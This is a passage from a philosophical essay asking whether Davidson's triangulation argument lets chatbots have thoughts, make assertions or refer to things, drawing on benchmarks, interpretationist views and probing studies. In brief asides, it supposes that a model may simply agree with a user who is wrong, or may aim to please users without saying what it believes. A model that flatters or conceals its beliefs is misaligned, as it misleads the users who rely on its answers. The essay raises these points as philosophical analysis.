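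The first of these comparisons is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, since the human assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of their messages. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that a direct comparison is difficult because the tasks differed between the collections. The gap in follow-up questions is much larger and harder to dismiss. In those chats, people made most of the effort to ensure that the two sides understood each other.

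Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages in real chats. A model passes an item if it asks a question where one seems necessary and answers directly where none is. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected by chance. They passed 96 per cent of the items that needed no question and 2 per cent of those that did. Some items are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing a question, though many people who type it would be happy with a list of causes. But a small model's score rose to 54 per cent when a second system predicted which messages would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask about them. Much of the failure therefore came from a habit learned in training rather than an inability to ask.

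That habit has been changing. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask questions before answering, and they tested how answering these questions affects users. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with a chatbot, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be working within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three chatbot replies that the researchers had prepared in advance. Two of them broke a stated requirement, for example by allowing two weeks for installation.

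Participants who had answered the chatbot's questions spent 55 seconds on average reading a reply, against 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty replies unchanged, against 39 per cent. They were also more likely to accept a fault when it concerned something the chatbot had asked about (60 per cent) than when it concerned something else (43 per cent). Yet they felt that the chatbot had understood them better. Davidson's lionesses watch each other as well as the gazelle, whereas in this experiment the chatbot's questions led people to watch it less closely.

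Coelho Mollo and Millière think that no amount of such checking could connect a model's words with the world. They argue that two speakers can agree on what they mean only if their words or thoughts already stand for something, so the connection must come from elsewhere. Davidson would disagree, because he thought that nothing settles which of its many causes a word is about until two creatures interact. He would therefore care whether the exchange is mutual. But he also held that communication requires each speaker to intend the other to interpret the words in a certain way, and counting questions does not show that intention.

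### Intentions and cooperation

Koťátko tests how much of a conversation we can describe without mentioning intentions. His first case is Mrs Malaprop's "a nice derangement of epitaphs", which Davidson had used to show that speakers' intentions matter more than conventions. A language model could detect that "derangement" and "epitaphs" are very unlikely words at this point in a discussion of a poem. It could then find likely words that closely resemble them, substitute "arrangement" and "epithets", and reply to the corrected sentence. Its reply would be what a sympathetic listener would have said. A reviewer told Koťátko that in such cases OpenAI's GPT-4.5 tended to interpret words as the speaker intended them, while the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 tended to give them their conventional meaning.

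In his second case, Pavel plays a trick on Karel. He tells Karel that Martial wrote excellent epigrams, knowing that Karel confuses epigrams with epitaphs and hoping he will amuse the company by replying with something about gravestones. For Davidson, an utterance means something when the hearer takes it as the speaker intended, but Pavel's sentence has a definite meaning even though he hopes Karel will misunderstand it. Koťátko argues that a system could play the same trick without any intentions, if its training favoured replies that people enjoy and it had a record of Karel's odd answers.

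He then argues that people also often talk without a definite intention, just to keep a conversation going or to avoid being left out of it. One phrase prompts the next, much as a model continues a text. If communication required a separate intention behind every remark, much human small talk would not count as communication either.

This is a fair warning against setting the standard too high, but Koťátko also gives an example in which habit doesn't help. A Czech and a German share a prison cell in São Paulo and need to agree on a plan. Neither knows the other's language, and both have only a few words of Portuguese. Each has to use words he thinks the other might know and fill the gaps with gestures. Davidson could say that people can chat out of habit because they first learned to talk in a similar situation, where they had to work out what another person meant. Because a chatbot has learned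 all three languages, it would be very useful to the prisoners but would never face their problem itself.

Koťátko predicts that ordinary usage will eventually decide whether models make assertions. "Assertion" is not a technical word like "arthritis", for which people defer to experts. Once everyone routinely asks models questions, disputes their answers and hears their arguments, he thinks it will be absurd to deny that they assert things. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, can accept this for the everyday word. He uses "assertion" in a narrower sense, for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word, and argues that models can't do this:

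1. A cooperative speaker must have what Almotahari calls discursive respect, which is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly.
2. Present models are incapable of discursive respect, so they are incapable of cooperative speech.
3. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, and this requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
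4. Present models therefore can't make assertions.

The idea of cooperation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari supports the second premise indirectly. You owe someone an apology or an explanation if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser while it is answering. In a joint activity, anyone who shows respect is owed it in return, since otherwise one side takes advantage of the other. If models had discursive respect for us, we would therefore owe them the same respect, but we don't owe it to them.

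This argument depends on the claim that anything that properly takes our aims into account is owed the same consideration in return. Almotahari suggests that models are owed nothing because nobody can harm them by ignoring them. Someone might conclude instead that a machine can cooperate fully and still be owed nothing, because rudeness doesn't hurt it. Almotahari also exempts conversations with very young children, where the adult takes most of the responsibility for the exchange and expects little in return. That exemption matters for Davidson, who has to explain how children come to communicate at all. Even if Almotahari is right that models are not full partners in conversation, they might still be in a small child's position.

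### A photograph of a bison

A woman photographs a large brown animal in long grass, sends the picture to a chatbot and asks what the animal is. The chatbot says it is a cow. She replies that it is a bison. The chatbot agrees, and mentions the hump above the shoulders and the beard.

The picture stays in the context, so when the woman sends her correction, the model computes a new reply from both the picture and her sentence. For the model, looking again consists of this computation, though some products also let it enlarge part of an image.

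The woman's side of the triangle is complete, because she responded to the bison when she photographed it and responds to the chatbot's answer by comparing it with what she saw. The bison is also causally connected to the model, since a horse in the same grass would probably have led to a different answer. A text-only model's answer would have depended entirely on her description.

What the model responds to is open to dispute. If the nearest shared cause decides this, the woman and the model may both be responding to the picture, because she is now looking at it on her phone. But the same reasoning would imply that two friends looking through a wildlife magazine are responding to the photographs, when they are obviously talking about bison. Davidson therefore also has to explain how people looking at pictures can be talking about animals. He could say that the friends have met animals outside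 magazines, whereas the model has only encountered them through images and text. Live video weakens this objection, because the woman can watch the bison itself while the model receives the view from her camera.

It is also unclear at first whether the model made an error, because its "cow" may cover bison, just as the odd man out in Davidson's crowd may use his word to cover fake cows. Further questions can rule this out, since they will usually elicit an explanation of how bison differ from domestic cattle, which conflicts with the model's first answer. Davidson's crowd only mutters one word, so there is no such explanation to check.

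The model responds to the woman's correction, since its answer changes, but triangulation also requires it to connect her response with the animal. It might say "you're right" to anyone who objected, and add a hump and a beard because such words often follow "bison". To test this, someone could send a picture of a cow with the same correction, and then both pictures with the opposite correction. If the model's second answer agrees with the correction whatever the picture shows, the model is responding to her and not to what she is talking about. If the answer depends only on the picture, the model isn't using her response. It connects the two only if its answer depends on both, so that her remark about a hump leads it to find one in the picture when there is one. So whether models give in to users who are wrong matters here as well as for the concept of error.

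At least one link in the triangle is missing. Davidson says that two creatures can use triangulation only if they recognise each other as "embodied minds" in a shared space and time. The photograph might be ten years old. The chatbot doesn't see the animal from a position of its own, can't walk round it, and can't see where the woman is looking. If the picture showed two animals, she would have to describe the one she meant or draw a circle round it.

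The model's history is disputed too. Davidson's two creatures come to link each other's sounds with cows because they often observe each other in front of cows. The model has never dealt with this woman before, and by tomorrow it may have no trace of her correction. In its favour, it learned from a great many captions what English speakers call the animals in pictures. Those captions come from far more people than any child has met, but none of those people was responding to the model. The woman and the model do exchange sentences, but the whole dispute is about whether the model tells her anything or understands that its first answer was false.

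### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a language model with the world. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. They doubt that linking these two kinds of representation gives either one the function of tracking anything in the world. In another design, which Google DeepMind used for Flamingo, engineers attach an image system to a language model without changing the language model's weights. The language model keeps whatever connection with the world it had, and on their view the pictures add nothing to it.

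Their own argument about feedback suggests that images would matter more if the rater could see them too. A rater who looks at the photograph and prefers the answer "bison" to "cow" is judging the model's response to something she can also see. Training on her choices should then favour states that track what is in the picture. She and the model share an object, which is usually not true of the model and a rater who sees only text. Her verdict still doesn't reach the model as a signal, however.

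Coelho Mollo and Millière treat robots in the same way. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and separate controls move the robot. If the robot drops a cup, nothing changes in the language model, so the body adds nothing to what its words are about. For later systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, engineers trained the model itself to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. Training then favours internal states that help the robot grasp the cup, and success depends on where the cup really is.

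Such a robot deals with things directly, which the text-trained model did not. But Davidson had already imagined a robot with sensors and the ability to learn, and denied that any of this would give it the idea of a mistake. He would want to add a partner. Suppose a person and a robot are at a table with two identical cups, and the person looks at one, points and says "that one". The robot can't find the right cup from the words alone, or by choosing the more conspicuous object. It has to use her response to find what she is responding to. If it reaches for the wrong cup, she can shake her head, and it can follow her finger again. Their situation would be close to that of Davidson's lionesses, provided the cups are equally near and the robot follows the gesture reliably when someone moves the cups.

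### Triangulation in degrees

A system can have some of these links and lack others, so triangulation plausibly comes in degrees. Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, develops this idea for teams of people and machines. His central notion is convergent cause, in which each party's response to an object depends on both the object and the other party's response to it. A "solitaire", by contrast, never observes anyone else responding to things. Quandt says one reason to count a machine as a solitaire is that it responds to a person or to an object, but not to the object in light of the person's response. The comparison of the two photographs would test for this last kind of response. He counts machines that work in teams with people as more than solitaires, because the people and machines respond to each other, but as less than agents. He adds that being in a team does not guarantee that a machine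 triangulates.

For Quandt, convergence is complete when the machine responds to the person as she responds to the object, and she notices this and acts on it. He still treats language as a threshold that separates thinkers from creatures that merely react together, so the degrees are steps towards that threshold. This fits Davidson's remark that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree in a growing child. It also lets someone say that a chatbot with a live camera is closer to triangulating than a text-only one, without claiming that either one thinks.

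His proposal for measuring the degrees is less convincing. He notes that people naturally presume an intention behind a machine's behaviour until something goes wrong, and he compares machines with sculptures, which can make viewers feel that they are meeting someone. He suggests that the stronger this response is, the further the machine's behaviour has converged with human action, at least from the person's point of view. But Davidson's example of the heat-seeking missile had already shown that people can have good grounds for attributing intentions to something that has none. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows how easily the measure can go wrong with a chatbot. Participants felt better understood after answering two questions, although the program used their answers only to choose between prepared paragraphs. They then accepted more of its faulty replies unchanged.

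## The case that the requirement itself is too strong

A chatbot's failure to triangulate counts against its having thoughts only if Davidson was right that thought requires triangulation. Several philosophers who accept much of his work think he was wrong. If they are right, one of the main reasons for denying that chatbots think disappears, along with Davidson's reason for denying that dogs do, though it does not follow that any chatbot thinks.

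### The man on the hillside

Davidson's argument from error holds that a creature has beliefs only if it grasps that beliefs can be false, and that it can get this idea only by communicating. Ludwig concentrates on the claim about communication. Suppose a walker sees a man standing on a hillside. She goes closer and, two minutes later, finds a small withered tree where she thought the man was. Her earlier and later beliefs conflict only because she also believes that two things can't be in the same place at once, that withered trees don't take root in minutes, and that men don't turn into trees. She has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and she makes most sense of the situation by deciding that she was wrong about the man. We do the same with other people when we make better sense of them by supposing that they are mistaken.

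Ludwig admits that the walker could change her mind like this without having the concept of a belief. But the example shows that if she has the concept, she has a use for it when nobody else is around. Davidson's argument depends on the opposite claim, that a creature outside communication would have no use for the concept.

Another creature might also provide a second point of view without sharing a language. We make sense of Malcolm's dog by supposing that it is wrong about where the cat went. Ludwig answers Davidson's doubt about how the dog thinks of the oak with Davidson's own comparison to temperature scales. If a dog's thoughts have a simpler structure than ours, several of our sentences may fit one of them equally well. Our concepts would then be too fine for the dog, but it could still have concepts of its own. Davidson can't answer that nothing thinks without language, because that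 is what his argument is supposed to prove.

Ludwig also questions why a thinker must actually have communicated with anyone. To find out whether a child has the concept of a prime number, we give her some numbers to sort, and it doesn't matter who taught her. In general, having a concept depends on what someone can do now. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, had likewise concluded that both of Davidson's arguments show, at best, that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating, and someone who has spent a whole life alone might be.

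This objection is weaker than the one about the hillside. Someone who could join a conversation if she met another speaker already has a language, or something very close to one. If the rest of Davidson's argument worked, thought would still require language, though not a history of using it with others.

### Two people watching the news

In his argument from causes, Davidson claims that a second creature settles which of a response's many causes the response is about. Ludwig asks us to imagine two people who watch the television news and exclaim at the same moment. Their exclamations have many causes in common, including the light from the screen, the electron beam that lit the screen of an old-fashioned set, the signal that drove the beam, the cable or radio waves that carried the signal, the studio, and events in some distant country.

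Davidson's rule was to choose the nearest cause that the two people share. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, points out that for two people watching television, this would be the light just in front of the screen, which is not what they are talking about. Watching them for longer doesn't help, because the whole causal chain recurs every evening. The chain is easy to see with television because people built it, but two farmers looking at a cow also share causes further back than the cow, including the bull that fathered it.

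Another problem is how to group the causes of a creature's responses, which Davidson recognised for a creature on its own. If a farmer occasionally says "cow" of a horse at dusk, her responses fit the category *cow* with a few mistakes, and *cow or horse at dusk* with none. Ludwig argues that the problem remains with two creatures, because the outward facts don't rule out the odd category for the pair. The same problem arises in deciding which of their responses count as alike.

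In practice we can tell what someone is responding to because we assume that other people notice what we notice and group things as we do. Davidson acknowledges this when he explains why we naturally take a child to be responding to tables. Ludwig objects that Davidson isn't entitled to this assumption. Davidson wanted to show that what people think depends on facts that any observer could gather without presupposing anything about minds, and what strikes us as similar is a fact about our own minds. The assumption is also about creatures like us, whereas an animal that detects magnetic fields might group things in ways that would never occur to a person. Ludwig sees no reason to rule out in advance that such an animal could think.

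Davidson could accept this much indeterminacy in the contents of thoughts, since he already accepted some indeterminacy in interpretation. But if two creatures can have thoughts despite this much indeterminacy, a solitary creature should be able to have them too.

### Perception without a partner

Ludwig's criticisms leave open what connects a thought with a cow. Tyler Burge answers this question for perception without appealing to a second creature. He opposed Davidson's social requirement in *Social anti-individualism, objective reference* (2003), and Davidson replied in the same issue of the journal. Burge later developed his account at length in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). His *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke* (2014) lists an externalist view of perceptual states first among the book's contributions.

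The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* explains how his account works. The light that reaches an eye is compatible with many different scenes, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same pattern. The visual system gets from the pattern to the scene by automatic processes. Burge thinks the sign that it has done so is perceptual constancy, which is psychologists' term for the capacity to represent something as the same although the stimulation changes a great deal. As a gazelle comes closer, its image on a lioness's retina grows, but she sees an animal that stays the same size. We can't explain this by describing only her retina, where the image keeps changing, so we have to mention the gazelle.

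Burge thinks biology helps narrow down which distant things an animal's perception represents. Scientists favour those that matter for the animal's activities, such as eating, finding its way, mating and escaping. The animal doesn't have to know any of this. Its visual system follows certain principles without representing them, just as the planets follow Kepler's laws without representing them.

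If this is right, Davidson's single lioness already responds to the gazelle, without needing a second lioness. Burge also thinks that Davidson, Quine and others demanded far too much intellect of perceivers, since an infant or an animal can see an object without having any concept of objectivity. The reviewer finds this criticism devastating as a whole but unfair to Davidson in one respect. Burge writes as if Davidson made all representation depend on actual conversations, but Davidson described the basic triangle as coming before language. This correction narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because the basic triangle still requires a second creature.

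Burge's account is limited because perception, as he understands it, isn't propositional, so seeing an oak doesn't amount to believing anything about it. Davidson always granted that animals discriminate well, and he could accept that the lioness perceives the gazelle while denying that she has beliefs about it. But he would have to give up the claim that a lone creature's responses are about nothing in particular. He would also need to explain why beliefs can't get their connection to things from perception, a possibility Burge accuses P. F. Strawson of overlooking.

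Burge's standard is also stricter than it may look. Salmon returning from the ocean rely partly on smell to find the stream where they hatched. Burge denies that this is perception because, as far as anyone knows, a salmon's sense of smell has no state that gives both the direction and the distance of anything. The reviewer thinks this is too strict, since the fish recognises the stream's odour through constantly changing mixtures of chemicals. Odd categories such as *cow or horse at dusk* raise the disjunction problem, and *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (2015) considers it as a problem for Burge too. His account deals better with how far away the cause of a perception is than with what kind of thing it is.

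### Picking blackberries alone

Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen defended Davidson in a 2016 book, *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, in which Verheggen wrote the part about thought and language. She agrees with critics that two creatures without language can't settle which aspect of a cause they are responding to. But she thinks the critics go wrong by treating the argument from error and the argument from causes separately. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, sets out a combined argument, which runs roughly as follows:

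1. The content of basic thoughts depends partly on what has typically caused them.
2. Any such cause has endless aspects, and nothing outside the thinker settles which of them matters.
3. The thinker must therefore help to settle it, by treating some causes as alike and others as different.
4. To do so, she must distinguish between what seems alike to her and what is alike, which takes the concept of error.
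5. She can have this concept only if she has settled disagreements with another speaker, because on her own she would always have the last word.
6. Thoughts with definite contents and the concept of error therefore arise together, and only through communication.

This argument offers an answer to the hillside example. The walker can learn from the difference between her earlier and later views only if each is already about something definite, and according to the argument, she couldn't have such views if she had never communicated.

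Verheggen supports the fifth step with a story about a "solitaire", someone who has never interacted with anybody. The solitaire regularly finds blackberries on a certain bush. One day there are none. She might conclude that the bush is now bare, or that she took a wrong turn and is at a different bush. Verheggen says that either conclusion will be correct by her own judgment, so nothing gives her the idea of being wrong. If two people disagree about the bush, however, neither can settle the matter just by deciding it.

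Ludwig calls this a very Davidsonian idea but doubts that it works. If the solitaire acts on a wrong decision, she will often learn from the consequences that it was wrong. The two pickers can disagree only if they already understand that one of them may be mistaken. If we assume they have that understanding, we should assume the solitaire has it too, and then new evidence can contradict what she believed.

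He argues further with a case similar to Swampman. By chance, some sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island form an exact physical copy of you, whom he calls Robin. Robin appears to gather blackberries. A few days later she appears disappointed, and makes sounds like a remark that the berries have gone and that this must be the same bush, because it is by the rock shaped like a duck's head. On another island, a second Robin forms on one beach and Friday, a copy of your best friend, forms on the other. They meet while looking for berries. When Robin makes her remark about the rock, Friday seems to reply that last week's bush was next to a rock shaped like a rabbit.

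If the solitary Robin has no thoughts, it is unclear what in the pair's behaviour would give them any. The obvious interpretation of Robin, that she speaks English as you do, works equally well for the pair. Suppose, however, that a completely different interpretation also fits everything the solitary Robin does, so that nothing determines what she means. A corresponding interpretation should then fit Friday before they meet, and Ludwig expects these two interpretations to keep fitting when Robin and Friday talk to each other. If they do, Friday's arrival still doesn't determine what Robin means. This is more a challenge than a proof, since some strange interpretations might fail once the two interact, but Ludwig has given a reason to doubt that all of them would.

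Verheggen does not try to show that they would, but replies that Ludwig has misunderstood the project by comparing patterns of behaviour from the outside. She says Davidson never meant to reduce thought to facts that we can describe without mentioning thought, so triangulation has to be described from the point of view of the people involved. She also objects that Robin speaks what sounds like English, with no account of what made this possible. Her own method is to suppose that the solitaire has thoughts and ask whether the solitaire could objectively settle a disagreement with herself. She finds that the solitaire couldn't, and concludes that the solitaire has no thoughts after all.

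A blog post, *Triangulation* (2021), applies this method and gets a different result. It gives the solitaire a map of the wood that shows the distances in paces between the trees. If she took a wrong turn, the next tree won't be where the map puts it. If she is at the right bush, the tree will be there, and she might find signs that birds have eaten the berries. None of this is conclusive, but the two explanations lead her to expect different things, so she can find out later that she chose the wrong one. The post also rejects a complaint in the 2016 book that critics beg the question by assuming that the solitaire has thoughts. It is fair to assume this in order to test it, and Verheggen's method makes the same assumption about the pair.

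### Which exchanges are settled

The critics have won the dispute over the argument from causes as Davidson usually stated it, because choosing the nearest shared cause does not determine what two people are talking about. Verheggen still thinks that the basic triangle picks out distant causes over near ones, but the television example counts against even that. There is also little dispute that the last premise of the argument in *Rational Animals* is unproved. Verheggen says that Davidson's frequent assertions about the concept of objectivity had little support beyond their intuitive appeal.

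Her combined argument is better, but it depends on the claim that a solitary thinker always has the final say on what is correct, and that looks false. If she took a wrong turn, she will be lost whatever she decides about the bush. Two people can also agree and both be wrong, so agreement can't be what makes an answer objective. Davidson himself insisted on the difference between being right and agreeing with others.

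The critics have been less successful in explaining what makes a solitary creature's beliefs about one thing and not another. Burge explains part of this for perception, and Ludwig is willing to doubt that anything independent of thought determines its content. Davidson assumes that something does, and Ludwig notes that his case for this is circular, because it relies on the public nature of language and on a tie between thought and language that the triangulation argument was supposed to establish. Verheggen accepts that Davidson gave no argument for the assumption but recommends it as a matter of method, because we should not give up too soon on explaining what meaning is. That is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation, but it doesn't show that there is one.

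Even if Verheggen's defence succeeds for people, it gives little guidance about a new and doubtful case like a chatbot. We can safely start by granting that two blackberry pickers have thoughts, since everyone agrees that people think. But when a farmer and a chatbot disagree about a cow, we can't start by granting that both have views to settle, because we want to know whether the chatbot has any.

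### Who benefits if a premise fails

Critics reject different premises of Davidson's argument, and which premise they reject affects which creatures could have beliefs. If a creature can have beliefs without the concept of a belief, that strengthens the case that both animals and models have them. The dog could believe that the cat is in the oak without understanding that it might be wrong. A chatbot could have beliefs even if it only imitates people when it discusses its own mistakes, though it would still need states that are about something.

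If the concept of error doesn't require communication, that matters most for animals. Whether an ape grasps that it can be wrong becomes a question for experiments, because its lack of language no longer rules this out. The change matters less for models, which already exchange sentences with people. It would give them a second possible source for the concept, since a model can run a program it has written and get a result it didn't predict, without anybody correcting it.

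Ludwig and Montminy's point that concepts are present abilities helps models but not dogs, which can't take part in a linguistic exchange now, whatever their past. Without the history requirement, a model's lack of past encounters with cows would no longer matter in itself. But a text-only model would still face an objection about its present abilities, because it can't respond to a cow in front of it, whereas Robin can see the blackberry bush and walk back to it.

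Burge's view helps the case for perceiving animals but not for a text-only model. Such a model never sees a cow, so it can't perceive one as constant across different views. It treats "cow", "COW" and many misspellings alike, but at most that makes it good at recognising a word. A model with a camera is a harder case, since it can recognise a cow from several angles. But Burge relies on an animal's needs to narrow down what its perception represents, and a chatbot doesn't need to eat or escape. Someone defending the case for models also can't easily combine Burge's view with Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training gives a model's states the function of tracking the world, because Burge denies that accuracy comes down to biological usefulness. Frequent false alarms about predators might benefit an animal by making it stronger and more agile, but it would still be misrepresenting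 its surroundings each time.

If Davidson was instead right that nothing determines what a lone creature thinks about, and wrong only that adding a companion changes this, then nothing determines what people think about either. But people clearly do think about definite things, so another premise must be false. Ludwig suspects it is the premise that publicly available facts alone must determine what someone thinks about. He thinks we can interpret others only by drawing on what we know of our own minds and assuming that theirs are similar. This would make chatbots harder to judge, because that assumption is much better supported for other people than for a machine.

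Someone might also deny that the content of basic thoughts depends on their typical causes, or restrict the claim to some thoughts, as Kuczynski did in his brain-in-a-vat objection. This change would help a text-only model more than any other, because its lack of contact with cows would no longer count against it. The model would then need some other connection to make its states about cows.

### Belief without the triangle

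It is possible to give up the triangle and keep Davidson's idea that we find out what a creature thinks by interpreting it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds in both Davidson and Daniel Dennett the bold view that, in ideal conditions, there is no gap between our best judgement of what someone believes and what she does believe. He expresses it with an imaginary Ideal Interpreter:

*x* believes that *p* if and only if an appropriately informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute to *x* the belief that *p*.

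The interpreter's initial information can't include what *x* believes, or the formula would be trivial. According to Byrne, Davidson's interpreter is a field linguist who starts from scratch, while Dennett's uses the methods we all use in everyday life but never loses concentration or misses anything. Dennett held that to be a believer is to be something whose behaviour we can reliably predict by these methods. One of his examples was a chess computer. People predict its moves best by treating it as an intelligent opponent that thinks, for instance, that it should get its queen out early.

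Dennett's interpreter can watch a creature from a distance without ever speaking to it. Verheggen argues that Davidson's account of meaning was social even in his early work, and she reports that he called radical interpretation an instance of triangulation. On her reading, an interpreter who only watches could not find out what a speaker means. Philosophers who adopt the general idea without triangulation are therefore closer to Dennett than to Davidson.

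Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this kind of view, which they call interpretationism, to language models. They describe it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is complex enough and those beliefs and desires best explain it. One objection is that a model has little room to act because it only produces text. They answer that a person who lived entirely through typed messages could still have beliefs, and that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could use a robot to fetch a bag of crisps on request.

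They also cite a study of economic games by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had played the responder first. A later version kept its offers the same, but asked for a smaller share as responder if it had played the proposer first. Programming agents provide much stronger evidence. They divide a large task into parts, write code, test it, and change their approach when something fails, often following a plan they have written out. A natural explanation is that the agent believes a certain file contains the fault and wants the tests to pass.

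Goldstein and Levinstein see several difficulties. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and it typically starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. The problem they take most seriously is that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, so it may not have stable aims. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess with you today has no interest in the poem a different agent wrote yesterday. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open. The two replies differ on how many believers there are and what they want, but both fit the same conversations, so an interpretationist would have to find behaviour that favours one of them.

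Dropping the triangle makes the question about models easier to investigate, but it has drawbacks. An interpretationist need not ask whether an agent understands that it could be wrong before saying that it believes its program will work. Her account then makes no use of Davidson's distinction between a creature whose expectations merely fail and one that recognises a mistake. She also needs another way to exclude his heat-seeking missile. The obvious grounds are that its behaviour is too simple, or that anyone who knows how it works has a better explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that many of their conditions for representing the world come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly, so there may be no sharp line between believers and other machines.

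The biggest problem with dropping the requirement is that it leaves unclear what a model's beliefs are about. Goldstein and Levinstein appeal to the causal chain that connects a model with cats through people's writing, and add that representation doesn't always follow a direct causal path. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. But the existence of a chain doesn't settle whether the model's states are about the cats or the sentences. Davidson's second observer was meant to settle that, even if it didn't succeed. The problem is less serious for a programming agent than for most models, because the agent opens and changes the files that its supposed beliefs concern, and those beliefs explain what it does to them. But when a text-only model answers a question about a sick cow, we could explain the answer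 equally well by its beliefs about cows or by its beliefs about what people write about cows.

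## What a model's words are about

When a text-only model answers a question about a sick cow, its answer depends both on cows and on what people have written about them. Davidson meant his rule of the nearest shared cause to settle which of several causes like these words are about. Ludwig's example of two people watching the television news already raises a problem for the rule, but applying the rule to a model shows more exactly where the two sides disagree.

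### The chain behind the word

Suppose a chatbot trained only on text tells a farmer that a cow with a swollen left side needs a vet at once. The causes of its word "cow" begin with cows in fields and barns. People saw them, and some wrote about what they saw. Others wrote about cows after only reading about them. Somebody stored this writing in files, a program divided it into tokens, and training adjusted the model's weights to predict those tokens. Years later the farmer looked at her own cow and typed a question, and the model computed its reply from her words and its weights.

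Two causal chains lead to the model's reply. The chain through training explains why the model uses "cow" as it does in any conversation, and the chain through the farmer's message explains why it produced this reply. On Davidson's view, the *typical* causes of a basic thought determine its content, so the training chain matters more for what "cow" means, though the farmer's message may settle which cow the reply is about.

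When a farmer writes to a model about his cow, the nearest cause of the reply is the tokens the model receives, which could be the same if he had no cow. In *The Second Person*, Davidson discusses a dog that responds to a bell, and he brings in a second creature to avoid settling on the nearest cause. We can therefore ask what happens when the model gets a partner.

### Three partners

The farmer is the model's obvious partner in triangulation because they respond to each other. If she rereads her message and the model replies to it, the text is their nearest shared cause. But if her response to the cow is the typing itself, the text is part of that response and can't have caused it. Everything that led her to type also led, through her message, to the model's reply, so the nearest shared cause is somewhere in her own nerves or fingers. Davidson's rule of picking the nearest shared cause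 gives this absurd answer because the model's line to the cow runs through the farmer, whereas he pictures separate lines from two creatures that meet at the table.

The rule works better if we compare how the farmer and the model came to use the word "cow". Cows prompted her uses directly and the model's through other people. Cows are therefore the common cause of both, unless she learned most of what she knows about cattle from the websites the model was trained on, in which case the nearest common cause is those websites.

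A writer of the training text is in much the same position as the farmer, since the model is connected to the cow the writer saw through the writer. But the model learned from many writers, who had different eyes and mostly saw different animals. The nearest common cause of nearly all their uses of "cow" is cows, together with other people's earlier use of the word. This is the best result for the model, but the model did nothing to bring it about, because the writers would have been talking about cows even if nobody had ever trained one. Davidson also wanted more than a shared cause. In a summary that James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*, he asked for "mutual and simultaneous responses" to things in the world and to one another, but most of the writers had finished writing years before the model existed.

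Suppose two companies train models on the same text. Someone asks both models which animal gives most of the milk people drink, and both answer "cow". They can also respond to each other, as agents do when they work on a task together. Cows are among the distant causes of both answers, but the text is the nearest cause the models share. If cows had been different and the text the same, the models would have been the same too. By Davidson's rule, these models are responding to text. If that settles what their words are about, a model that produces "Cows have four stomachs" may be correctly describing what people often write, and a farmer who applies the sentence to her cow has misunderstood it.

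This result is a problem for the other two pairings, because changing a model's partner changes nothing in the model. Either its words are about different things with different partners, or the rule doesn't determine what they are about. A follower of Davidson could refuse to count two models as a pair on the ground that neither is a speaker. But then the farmer's or the writer's own contact with cows is all that determines what the word "cow" is about, and the model only uses the word as they do.

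The model's defender can reply that two students who have read the same encyclopaedia article about Peano are in much the same position as the two models, since the article is the nearest cause they share. The students are still talking about Peano, so the rule is wrong about people, and what it implies about models counts for little. Davidson could reply that the students learned other words, such as "man" and "book", from dealing with men and books. That is a good reply, but it relies on his history requirement instead of the nearest shared cause.

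Davidson also requires that teacher and learner naturally group things alike, and researchers can partly test whether a model meets this condition. If its internal states grouped places or colours as we do, that would remove one reason to doubt that its words are about the same things as ours.

### Maps made from text

An early study concerned colour. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues from 2021, which found that a model trained on text recovers much of the geometry of colour space, the arrangement in which orange lies between red and yellow. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did something similar for places and dates, on a much larger scale, with Meta's Llama-2 models. They gave a model a name, such as that of a town, and recorded the numbers *h* that it computed. They then looked for fixed multipliers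 *w* that would turn those numbers into a latitude:

latitude ≈ *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Researchers call such a formula a linear probe. They choose the multipliers using some of the towns and test them on others. The usual score, R², is 1 if the probe is always right and 0 if it does no better than giving the average latitude every time. Gurnee and Tegmark built probes that scored 0.88 to 0.91 for the position of places and 0.79 to 0.84 for the year historical figures died. They took this as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) has since found dates and locations in the lists of numbers that language models output for a text, without access to the models' inner layers.

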